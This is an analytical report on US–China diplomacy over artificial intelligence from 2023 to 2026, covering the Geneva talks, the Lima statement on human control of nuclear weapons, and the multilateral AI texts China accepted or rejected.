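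The two governments did not announce who would attend the talks, at what level or when. They also did not mention an emergency line, although the Times reported that Xi and Wang had seemed serious about wanting one. Most importantly, neither president publicly told officials to reach an agreement. The summit gave officials only a weak mandate to discuss a subject the presidents had named.

### From Woodside to Bangkok

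The military agreement was more specific. China agreed to restore all three military channels it had cancelled in 2022 and to resume high-level contacts. The Chinese ministry added that both would happen "on the basis of equality and respect". Biden argued that misunderstandings cause accidents and said the lack of contact had been worrying.

General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, held a video meeting with his Chinese counterpart on 21 December, five weeks after the summit. Defence officials met at the Pentagon in January. That month an American official expected the two countries' theatre commanders to speak within months, but the governments were still planning a call in late August. A working group on crisis communications had also met by November 2024. That year, for the first time, each country warned the other before launching an intercontinental missile.

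Drug cooperation moved quickly too. A joint working group started on 30 January 2024, and by November, according to the United States, China had put more than 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under control. In both cases the presidents had given their officials specific tasks, such as holding a named meeting or restricting a chemical.

For AI, officials first had to decide what the talks were for. Sullivan and Wang discussed this during more than 12 hours of meetings in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. Wang was foreign minister and also headed the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, so he could speak for both the diplomats and the party's foreign policy staff. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi* (2024), they confirmed their interest in discussing the safety and risks of advanced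 AI and expected to hold the dialogue in the spring.

In Bangkok, Sullivan also defended the export controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a narrow range of technology. The two sides welcomed discussing the issue further in their economic channels, including those led by the US treasury and commerce secretaries. Washington could therefore direct China's complaints about chips to those channels, and presumably hoped China would raise them only there. But soon after the meeting Sullivan said publicly that more restrictions were coming, and China had no reason to confine its objections to the economic channels.

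### One day in Geneva

The one-day AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the summit. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the agencies on each side. Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese statement, *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, adds the name of China's lead official.

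| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the Foreign Ministry |
| Agencies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

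None of the three leaders was a minister or vice minister. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry. China didn't list its Commerce Ministry either, although its delegation spoke at length about export controls. The US Commerce Department, which administers those controls, did attend. Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as at least as much about that relationship as about technology.

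American officials had set expectations low. The White House announced only that the governments would "exchange views" on the risks of advanced systems (*Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, 2024). An official told reporters that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety" and would explain their domestic rules. He expected no joint statement and ruled out a focus on technical collaboration (South China Morning Post, *US and China set first high-level talks on artificial intelligence, US officials say*). So the lack of a joint text afterwards doesn't show that a negotiation had failed.

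The Chinese announcement was broader. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the senior US official also described the talks as a chance to "directly communicate respective areas of concern" and said the United States would raise the Chinese military's growing focus on AI. The official wouldn't comment on whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

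Four people who attended told the Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chinese representatives also proposed joint research and development, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), although the Americans had ruled this out beforehand. The Times wrote that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, though the delegates showed reporters little sign of them at the time.

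Sullivan has offered two explanations for the Chinese response. The first is that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The second is that Chinese leaders were less convinced that AI would soon match humans at every mental task. They were more interested in spreading existing AI through the economy, so losing control of a far more powerful system seemed abstract to them.

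The two governments published separate statements the next day. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive", stressed AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Beijing called the exchange professional and constructive. It wanted the UN to lead in governing AI, and it reported taking a "stern stance" on American restrictions. According to the Chinese statement, both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and reaffirmed the "important consensus" from the summit. Separate statements let each side include its own complaint, which would have been much harder in a joint statement.

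### Why there was no second round

Sullivan returned to the subject with Wang near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reported that they had agreed on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting with Chinese Communist Party Politburo Member* (2024) mentioned next steps on AI safety and risk but no second round. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

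American officials had said they wanted to continue the talks. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, suggested that the two governments could compare how they aligned advanced AI with human values. Sullivan later attributed the slow pace to Beijing's suspicion and lack of urgency. He recalled advising Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested.

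Neither government seems to have published a direct explanation of what happened to the second round, so the Chinese account has to be inferred from related statements by officials and state media. At the August meeting, Wang demanded that Washington stop suppressing China in science and technology. After Geneva, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* reported that observers blamed Washington's "obsession" with treating AI as a field of competition. A week after the talks, analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, also expected the export controls to remain a source of friction in any later round.

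The chip controls can't be the whole explanation, because Beijing objected to them throughout 2024 and still kept the military and drug channels open. It even agreed in principle to more talks on AI. But the controls probably did more damage to the AI talks than to the military and drug talks, because they concerned the same technology. American officials were asking China to worry about the most advanced AI while denying it the chips to build such systems, and Beijing could easily have seen the two as one policy.

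Washington may not have pushed very hard either. In November 2024, a senior official listed the channels the administration most wanted to keep working as "law enforcement and mil-mil in particular", and did not include AI. The United States also held an election that month, and Beijing had little reason to hurry into another round of talks with a government about to leave office.

The bargaining explanation partly fits, because China used the talks to seek relief from the controls and got none. But the published accounts don't describe Chinese officials offering a safety commitment in exchange for chips, so China may never have proposed such a deal.

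Ryan Hass, a former White House official who worked on Xi's 2015 state visit, blames the failure on poor preparation. In the podcast *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), he called the Biden administration's single attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. Better groundwork might have produced a common agenda, but the difference was already visible in the two Woodside readouts, and preparation alone wouldn't have made China stop caring about chips.

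MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The published lists of delegates only partly support this. China's lead official was a diplomat, but its science, industry and internet agencies also took part, and the two Americans in charge held policy posts. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which doesn't match either government's statement.

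### What officials can do with a mandate to talk

Geneva is a useful test of working-level talks because the officials were told to meet but not to agree on anything. Both delegations still explained their own countries' policies. Much of this was already public, but the meeting let each side ask how the other's rules worked.

China has several bodies with some responsibility for AI, and the Americans also learned which of them the Foreign Ministry would bring to a meeting about risk. This knowledge would have been more valuable if the same people had met again.

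Officials can test wording as well. After Woodside, the Chinese ministry mentioned only talks on "AI", but after Geneva it said that both sides recognised the risks of AI technology. This was a small change, and Chinese officials had already accepted similar language at Bletchley, but they were now using it in an account of talks with the United States. Sullivan writes that the two sides also identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, but he doesn't name the areas.

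In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, and that November a senior American official said the two governments' conversations on AI had paved the way for both. The Geneva talks could only have helped with the Chinese resolution that summer, because China had backed the American one in March, two months before Geneva. Earlier contacts such as the Bangkok meeting may have helped with the American resolution.

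Former officials most often defend such talks as a way to gather information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She argued that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including where it is failing. Chu was speaking about dialogue in general, and the information from Geneva was hard to interpret. The Americans heard Chinese officials dismiss the danger of runaway AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, has since questioned Chinese claims to be uninterested in the most advanced AI and unaware of its risks. He puts more weight on the public remarks of Chinese technologists, because "sometimes they say what they think".

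Critics can fairly say that Geneva produced nothing anyone could hold China to. Geopolitechs described the talks as producing "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". At the time, *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quoted the view that their success would depend on whether they continued, which they did not.

It is less clear that the talks failed because only Xi can commit China. The Chinese delegation may well have lacked the authority to agree to a text, but the Americans had announced in advance that they weren't seeking one, so that authority was never tested. Avoiding a negotiation, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for future talks, didn't keep the discussion on risk either. Geneva was officially just an exchange of views, and the Chinese side still brought up export controls.

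Sullivan concedes that the meeting had no significant results but considers it important that it happened at all. He describes it separately from the negotiation over nuclear weapons, which took more than a year and ended with wording that both presidents accepted.

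## Lima and human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

The two presidents approved that wording on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, where they met alongside the APEC summit. Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier, so this was probably Biden's last chance to reach any agreement with Xi in person. The White House wrote in its readout that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

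### What the sentence covers

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the main Chinese readout beside the American one. The two use the same words about nuclear weapons, except that in the Chinese version the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it. After Woodside, the two governments' sentences on AI had shared little beyond "government talks". The close match in Lima suggests that officials worked out the wording together.

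The two readouts differ more on the rest of the AI passage. The White House also reported that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits both points. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a supplementary account by the spokesperson of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them among the "common understandings". Beijing therefore accepted both points publicly but gave them less prominence.

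Neither government used "AI" in its sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, though the sentence comes in a paragraph about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for that year's conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence contains neither "informing", which would cover early warning of an attack and advice on targets, nor "executing", which would cover carrying out the order.

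Under the Lima wording, an AI system could interpret radar data, report incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person then gave the order. Nothing agreed in Lima addresses the risk that this person would be acting on a false alarm. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch.

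The presidents also left "human control" undefined. If a leader ordered a system in advance to retaliate automatically after an attack, a government could argue that a human had made the decision. Only the separate sentence about prudent development of military AI covers conventional weapons, and it does not prohibit any.

The two governments published no means of checking compliance with this political commitment, named no agency to carry it out, and set no date to discuss it again. Compliance would be hard to check because, as Sullivan has pointed out, inspectors can count missiles and warheads much more easily than algorithms.

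### How the two sides reached the wording

Washington was asking Beijing to accept a policy the United States already had. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, had urged a US commission on AI to stress human control over nuclear decisions. The group says the commission's final report influenced the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which requires a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In a July 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France described their commitment to human control as consistent with long-standing policy.

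The administration publicly floated the idea for China on 2 June 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council begin by notifying one another of missile launches, which might lead to further measures, including keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and use of nuclear weapons. He gave few details, and it isn't publicly known when American officials first proposed specific wording to Beijing in private.

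At Woodside, Washington got neither the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons that the press had predicted nor a formal dialogue on the subject. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides told the New York Times that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi instead. The most sensitive AI question was thus left to two senior officials who already met regularly, while the Geneva delegation discussed AI risk more broadly.

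Before Woodside, a former US official told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit", and experts saw nuclear command as a likely candidate. Sullivan has since written that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He cites Beijing's usual suspicion of American proposals and Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies, which meant that agreeing with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow. Lawfare suggested at the time that the United States may also have had nothing new to offer, because it had already made the promise on its own, and that people tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

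American officials kept up the public pressure. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean of the State Department said that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", The Edge Malaysia reported.

Sullivan spent three days in Beijing that August and met Wang, Xi and Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to Global Times (2024). Meetings with China's leader and senior diplomatic and military officials could plausibly have brought progress on the nuclear sentence, but no published account places a breakthrough there. A senior American official told Reuters (2024) during the trip that the Chinese had shown some willingness "to start nibbling around the margins of arms control" but hadn't followed through. The official said the conversation was moving in "fits and starts", and the White House summaries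 of Sullivan's meetings didn't mention that conversation.

Two weeks later, China also declined to sign a multilateral text on human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Governments adopted the non-binding text on 10 September at a summit on military AI in Seoul, in which China took part (Fortune, 2024). In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing had moved from that refusal to agreement in two months. He said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. When another reporter suggested that he had obviously negotiated the statement beforehand, he replied only that "We did not have this agreement at Woodside" and that they had it now.

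The public appeals, the refusal in Seoul and the final texts are on record. There is little evidence about the private negotiation beyond the New York Times report and Sullivan's recollection, published more than a year after Lima, of how long it took. Sullivan had a reason to present the result as hard-won, though the failure at Woodside supports his account. It is unclear who drafted the Chinese text, whether the military commented on it and when Xi approved it.

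Unofficial dialogues may have helped produce the Lima wording, but the evidence is thin. American scholars and retired officials had resumed semi-official exchanges on nuclear weapons with Chinese academics, who told them that China's policies had not changed. Such meetings could have let each side explain what it meant by human control. Sullivan calls unofficial talks on AI valuable but no substitute for talks between governments, and he does not credit them with any part of the Lima wording. Outside influence is clearest on the American side, where the Arms Control Association had lobbied for the policy that Washington later asked Beijing to match.

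### The arms-control talks that Beijing closed

While Sullivan and Wang were negotiating, the official channel on nuclear arms control was breaking down. It had opened in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, when Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that it was the first such meeting in nearly five years. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its growing nuclear forces, but one senior US official said afterwards, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them".

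*China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and avoid dangerous encounters in space. The list of topics in *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) does not include AI.

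The White House said Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that working-level consultations should continue on arms control, among other subjects. By 1 May 2024, China had declined another round and given no substantive response to the American proposals, according to a State Department spokesperson cited in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024).

Beijing did not give its reason publicly until 17 July. Answering a question from a Chinese news agency, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks, so China had decided to "hold off" discussing a new round (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Lin said communication could continue if Washington respected China's "core interests".

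The dates of US arms sales to Taiwan show that they do not fully explain why China declined further nuclear talks. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington approved after the November meeting. Two, worth $375 million together, came in December and February. Biden also signed a law in April with $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. The other two packages, worth $660 million together, came in June, after China had already declined to meet. Arms sales may have been Beijing's objection from the start, or they may have given it a good public reason to avoid talks it had never much wanted. Sullivan complained in a June 2023 speech that China would not discuss its nuclear forces in any depth or separate nuclear stability from other disputes.

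### Why a sentence was easier than a meeting

Four months after Lin's announcement, Xi agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons. It required much less of China than arms control would have, though the subjects seem close. China did not have to provide figures or limit its weapons. At a further round of arms-control talks, Chinese officials would have faced questions about an arsenal that the Pentagon expected to grow from 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. Sullivan drew the same distinction in Lima, saying that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, while reducing nuclear risk means avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

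China's Foreign Ministry put the sentence on nuclear weapons in its paragraph on AI, a subject it was already discussing with Washington. It did not have to reopen the talks it had broken off over Taiwan or drop its objection to the arms sales. The wording was also narrower than the texts Western governments had endorsed. China had an equal part in writing the joint statement with the United States, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of many signatories.

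The leaders succeeded where their arms-control officials had failed. The arms-control talks were held a level or two below Sullivan and Wang and had produced nothing that either leader could announce. Sullivan and Wang, who were also officials, had kept their own channel open, and both had direct access to their presidents.

The Woodside summit had little to do with which negotiation survived. The presidents endorsed further arms-control consultations there, but within six months Beijing had declined to hold them. They announced nothing about AI in nuclear command, yet negotiations on that subject ended in an agreement. A summit mandate therefore didn't protect officials' talks from disputes over Taiwan or from Beijing's dislike of the subject.

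The authority explanation fits the Lima agreement fairly well. A promise about nuclear weapons concerns the armed forces as well as the Foreign Ministry, and Xi leads both. Dean's appeal in May was a rough test of this explanation, because a ministry spokesperson could have answered it in one sentence if the leadership had authorised a reply, and apparently none did. But the ministry would also have stayed silent if Xi had the authority to agree and didn't want to yet. Xi could also have approved the words in August, or at any other time, and let Wang announce them. The episode supports the view that Xi's consent was necessary, but it doesn't show that he had to meet Biden to give it.

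There is good evidence for the timing explanation too. The readouts match, and Sullivan described a long negotiation, both of which suggest that officials had prepared the text in advance. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, since each already intended to keep humans in control. Sullivan's description of Chinese scepticism suggests that they had more to settle than that. If officials finished the text well before November and saved it for Lima, the summit served as a deadline or an occasion to announce it. If Beijing agreed only in the last few days, the prospect of a final meeting with Biden may have persuaded it. The date the two sides finished the text would help show which happened, but it isn't public.

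Bargaining better explains why the arms-control talks closed than why China agreed to the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Beijing openly made the talks conditional on American behaviour over Taiwan, but there was no visible exchange of concessions in Lima. Xi objected to American export controls, Biden defended them, and Sullivan said they would continue until the end of the term. China may have gained some status, and its foreign ministry described Xi as meeting Biden "upon request". Both leaders could also present their countries as responsible nuclear powers. But they could have gained most of these benefits from the meeting without the sentence.

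### A first norm or a restatement

Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the agreement a "big victory" for Biden. Sullivan made a more modest case. He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he was concerned that two countries with large arsenals and advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. On this view, the agreement was valuable because it gave them a principle to work from. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, cites the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons.

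MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the statement amounted to a formal agreement. They think each country was describing a policy it would have followed anyway, for its own reasons, with neither making its restraint depend on the other's. They suggest this approach as a model for later AI talks.

The Lima sentence restated existing US policy in weaker terms. For China, the public commitment was new, though there is no evidence that it changed how the Chinese military planned to use nuclear weapons. China's long delay in making the commitment suggests that it had drawbacks, probably diplomatic ones. China had to accept an American idea and take a different position from Russia, and other governments could now quote the sentence back to it.

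The Lima agreement has some value, but less than a norm that officials have tested in practice. There was also no guarantee that it would outlast Biden's presidency. When asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement it, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not".

### China's position after Lima

Some American experts treated the sentence as a starting point. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published in April 2025, after Trump took office, suggested that Washington follow it with an official dialogue with China on military AI. At Shenzhen in November 2026, the presidents returned to the subject of human involvement in military decisions.

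China had a chance to accept a broader commitment on 1 December 2025, when governments at the United Nations voted on the General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons completely. These systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, while the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against.

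| Text | What humans must control | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Not a co-author |
| Seoul summit text, September 2024 | "All actions" concerning nuclear use | Did not sign |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Abstained |

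China accepted only the narrowest of these texts, which was also the only one it had negotiated with the United States alone, so one cannot tell from the record whether the scope or the setting mattered more to China. The UN vote is a poor guide to support for human control in general, because the United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution even though they had promised more than China did in Lima. China's abstention did not extend its Lima commitment, but it did not contradict it either, since a country can keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands without accepting a demand about its whole command system.

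*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, includes a chapter on security in emerging fields. White papers set out policy for the public and are not orders to the missile forces. No order on human control from the Central Military Commission is publicly known. China may not have needed one if its officers already required a human decision. In that case, it could keep the Lima commitment without changing anything, and outsiders could not distinguish this from a commitment that nobody had passed on to the armed forces.

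## What China accepted on AI without a US president, 2021 to 2026

China has accepted many international texts on AI at meetings without a US president to negotiate with. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics under which people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. UNESCO's members then included China but not the United States. China later joined a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, two UN resolutions, a declaration with France and a statement in Paris. It also turned down two documents on military AI. Like the published US–China texts on AI, none of the texts China accepted is a treaty.

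### Bletchley, the UN, France and Paris

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks before the Woodside summit. Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that China had agreed to work with other countries to manage the risks of AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have a bigger role in governing AI.

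The declaration, which a vice minister accepted for China, went further on the dangers of AI than anything Beijing published about Xi's meeting with Biden at Woodside. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They also named the risk that people might fail to control such systems.

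The governments at Bletchley promised so little action, though, that one could comply without changing anything at home. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to identify and understand the risks, and to act on them "as appropriate". They could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

Wu probably did not decide China's position. Xi had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles, in Beijing on 18 October, so Wu could accept similar language two weeks later without asking for a new policy. Bletchley is good evidence that China can make a commitment on AI without a US–China summit, but weak evidence that a ministry can make one without Xi's approval.

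China and the United States co-sponsored the two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, which required even less. The United States led the first, adopted in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for development. China led the second, adopted in July, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. China acted through its UN mission, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced the Chinese text. Both resolutions are nonbinding recommendations and leave out military AI. Each had more than 100 co-sponsors, so China and the United States gave up little by supporting them.

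Xi himself issued the declaration with France, together with President Emmanuel Macron, on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit and eight days before the Geneva talks. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) reported that it had ten points, including cooperation on AI risks and a shared aim of "secure, reliable, and trustworthy AI". China Daily reported that the two countries also agreed to help other states, particularly developing ones, defend against cyber threats, including those related to AI.

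In the same month, Beijing agreed a ten-point text on AI with Paris and complained to Washington about chips. The difference may have more to do with China's relationships with the two countries than with AI itself, since its main grievance over chips was with Washington. Xi was present for the declaration with France, so it fits the authority explanation if that explanation is about him, but not the stricter claim that China needs to be meeting an American president.

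During Macron's state visit to China in December 2025, he and Xi issued a statement on global governance that names their 2024 AI declaration as one of the texts it builds on (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). This was a modest follow-up, but the second round of US–China talks promised in 2024 had still not taken place.

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, Macron hosted an AI summit in Paris. Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special representative, according to the Chinese government. More than 30 countries signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, according to China Daily (2025). China was among them, but the United States and Britain were not, according to a headline from Tsinghua University.

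The bargaining explanation, at least in its narrow form, does not fit the Paris statement well. The United States had rejected the text, so China cannot have signed it in return for an American concession. China may still have gained status by signing, since doing so when the United States refused made it look cooperative to the other participants, and the statement's general aims committed it to little.

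China also hosts its own AI conference. Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the organisers published a *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026). The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended. American officials took part in that summer's AI meetings only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The host can issue a chair's statement without the signatures of the countries present, so it doesn't commit them to anything. Still, the conference suggests that Xi does not reserve discussion of AI for American visitors.

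### Military AI

China has been more selective about military texts. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a non-binding document that governments could endorse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares support for these documents. The figure for the 2026 document comes from the longer list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

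| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

In February 2023, nine months before Woodside, China endorsed the Hague document, which set out general principles on military AI. Ministries may therefore be able to agree to general principles on both civilian and military AI, while only Xi can accept specific limits on either.

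China refused to endorse the Seoul document, which was more specific and included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. It also declined to endorse the 2026 A Coruña document, which France, Britain and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, did endorse. RSIS notes that the A Coruña document leaves out human control of nuclear weapons, although an expert commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on it. The nuclear passage seems the obvious reason for China's refusal in Seoul, given the narrower wording Beijing accepted in Lima, but it doesn't explain the refusal in A Coruña.

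China's delegate in A Coruña supported the principle of human control. Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said countries should "ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This statement covered a wider range of weapons than the Lima sentence. Li also said that China would not enter an AI arms race.

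Li could say this because it was already Chinese policy. In December 2021, China had submitted a position paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons that used much the same language about human control. A fairly junior official can evidently repeat an approved principle in front of 85 governments. Endorsing a document is harder because it also means accepting the rest of the text.

Beijing has not published a full explanation of its refusal. Geopolitechs summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the city's Communist Party newspaper. Jin argued that "responsible use" was too vague, that the rules could lock in the lead of countries already ahead, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since a text too vague to mean anything would hardly slow Chinese weapons research. Jin argued more persuasively that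 governments cannot easily check one another's military software, so each has reason to fear that a rival will endorse the rules and ignore them.

Washington's refusal in 2026 made China's less conspicuous. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) also reports that tension between the United States and Europe made some other governments reluctant to sign. However, China had refused in Seoul when the United States accepted, so it was willing to refuse without the United States.

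Who ran a process does not fully explain whether China accepted its outcome. China joined the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Britain ran in 2023, but it did not support the 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear command, even though Beijing says it prefers the UN as a forum. RSIS found that no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, so China's rivals shared its reluctance.

So far the record fits a split between principles, which lower officials can accept, and specific military limits, which have needed Xi. But the refusals don't show why. Li may have lacked the authority to endorse the A Coruña document, or Xi, who could have told him to sign, may not have wanted China to endorse it.

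### Whether the summit texts are firmer

American officials could reasonably reply that these commitments do little for the United States. The Bletchley and UN texts are vague and have many parties, so they give China no specific obligations to the United States. China made its Paris promises to France and the other signatories, so Washington has no standing to enforce them. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a dangerous system, the Bletchley Declaration would not require China to notify the United States.

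The summit texts are not uniformly better.

| Text | Acting for China | Most specific promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Vice minister | Cooperate to understand the risks of the most advanced AI | Another summit in 2024 |
| Woodside, 2023 | Xi | Hold government talks on AI | No date given |
| China–France declaration, 2024 | Xi | Work together on AI risks and governance | Leaders cited it again in December 2025 |
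| Lima, 2024 | Xi | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | None announced |
| Washington, 2026 | Xi | Hold a dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents | Next exchange due in November 2026 |

The Woodside commitments were vaguer about the danger than the Bletchley text, but Washington could check whether China attended the talks, and Chinese officials came to Geneva six months later. At Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No text that Wu or Zhang accepted reserved a specific decision for humans. The Washington summit set a date and a task, so outsiders can at least check whether the meeting takes place and whether a channel exists.

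The advantage of the summit texts is therefore that they are narrow and bilateral. They have no more legal force than the texts China accepted without a US president. Politically, they carry Xi's name, but so does the declaration with France, and he lent some of his authority to the Paris statement by sending a personal representative. It is equally unclear for both groups whether Chinese ministries treat the texts as orders.

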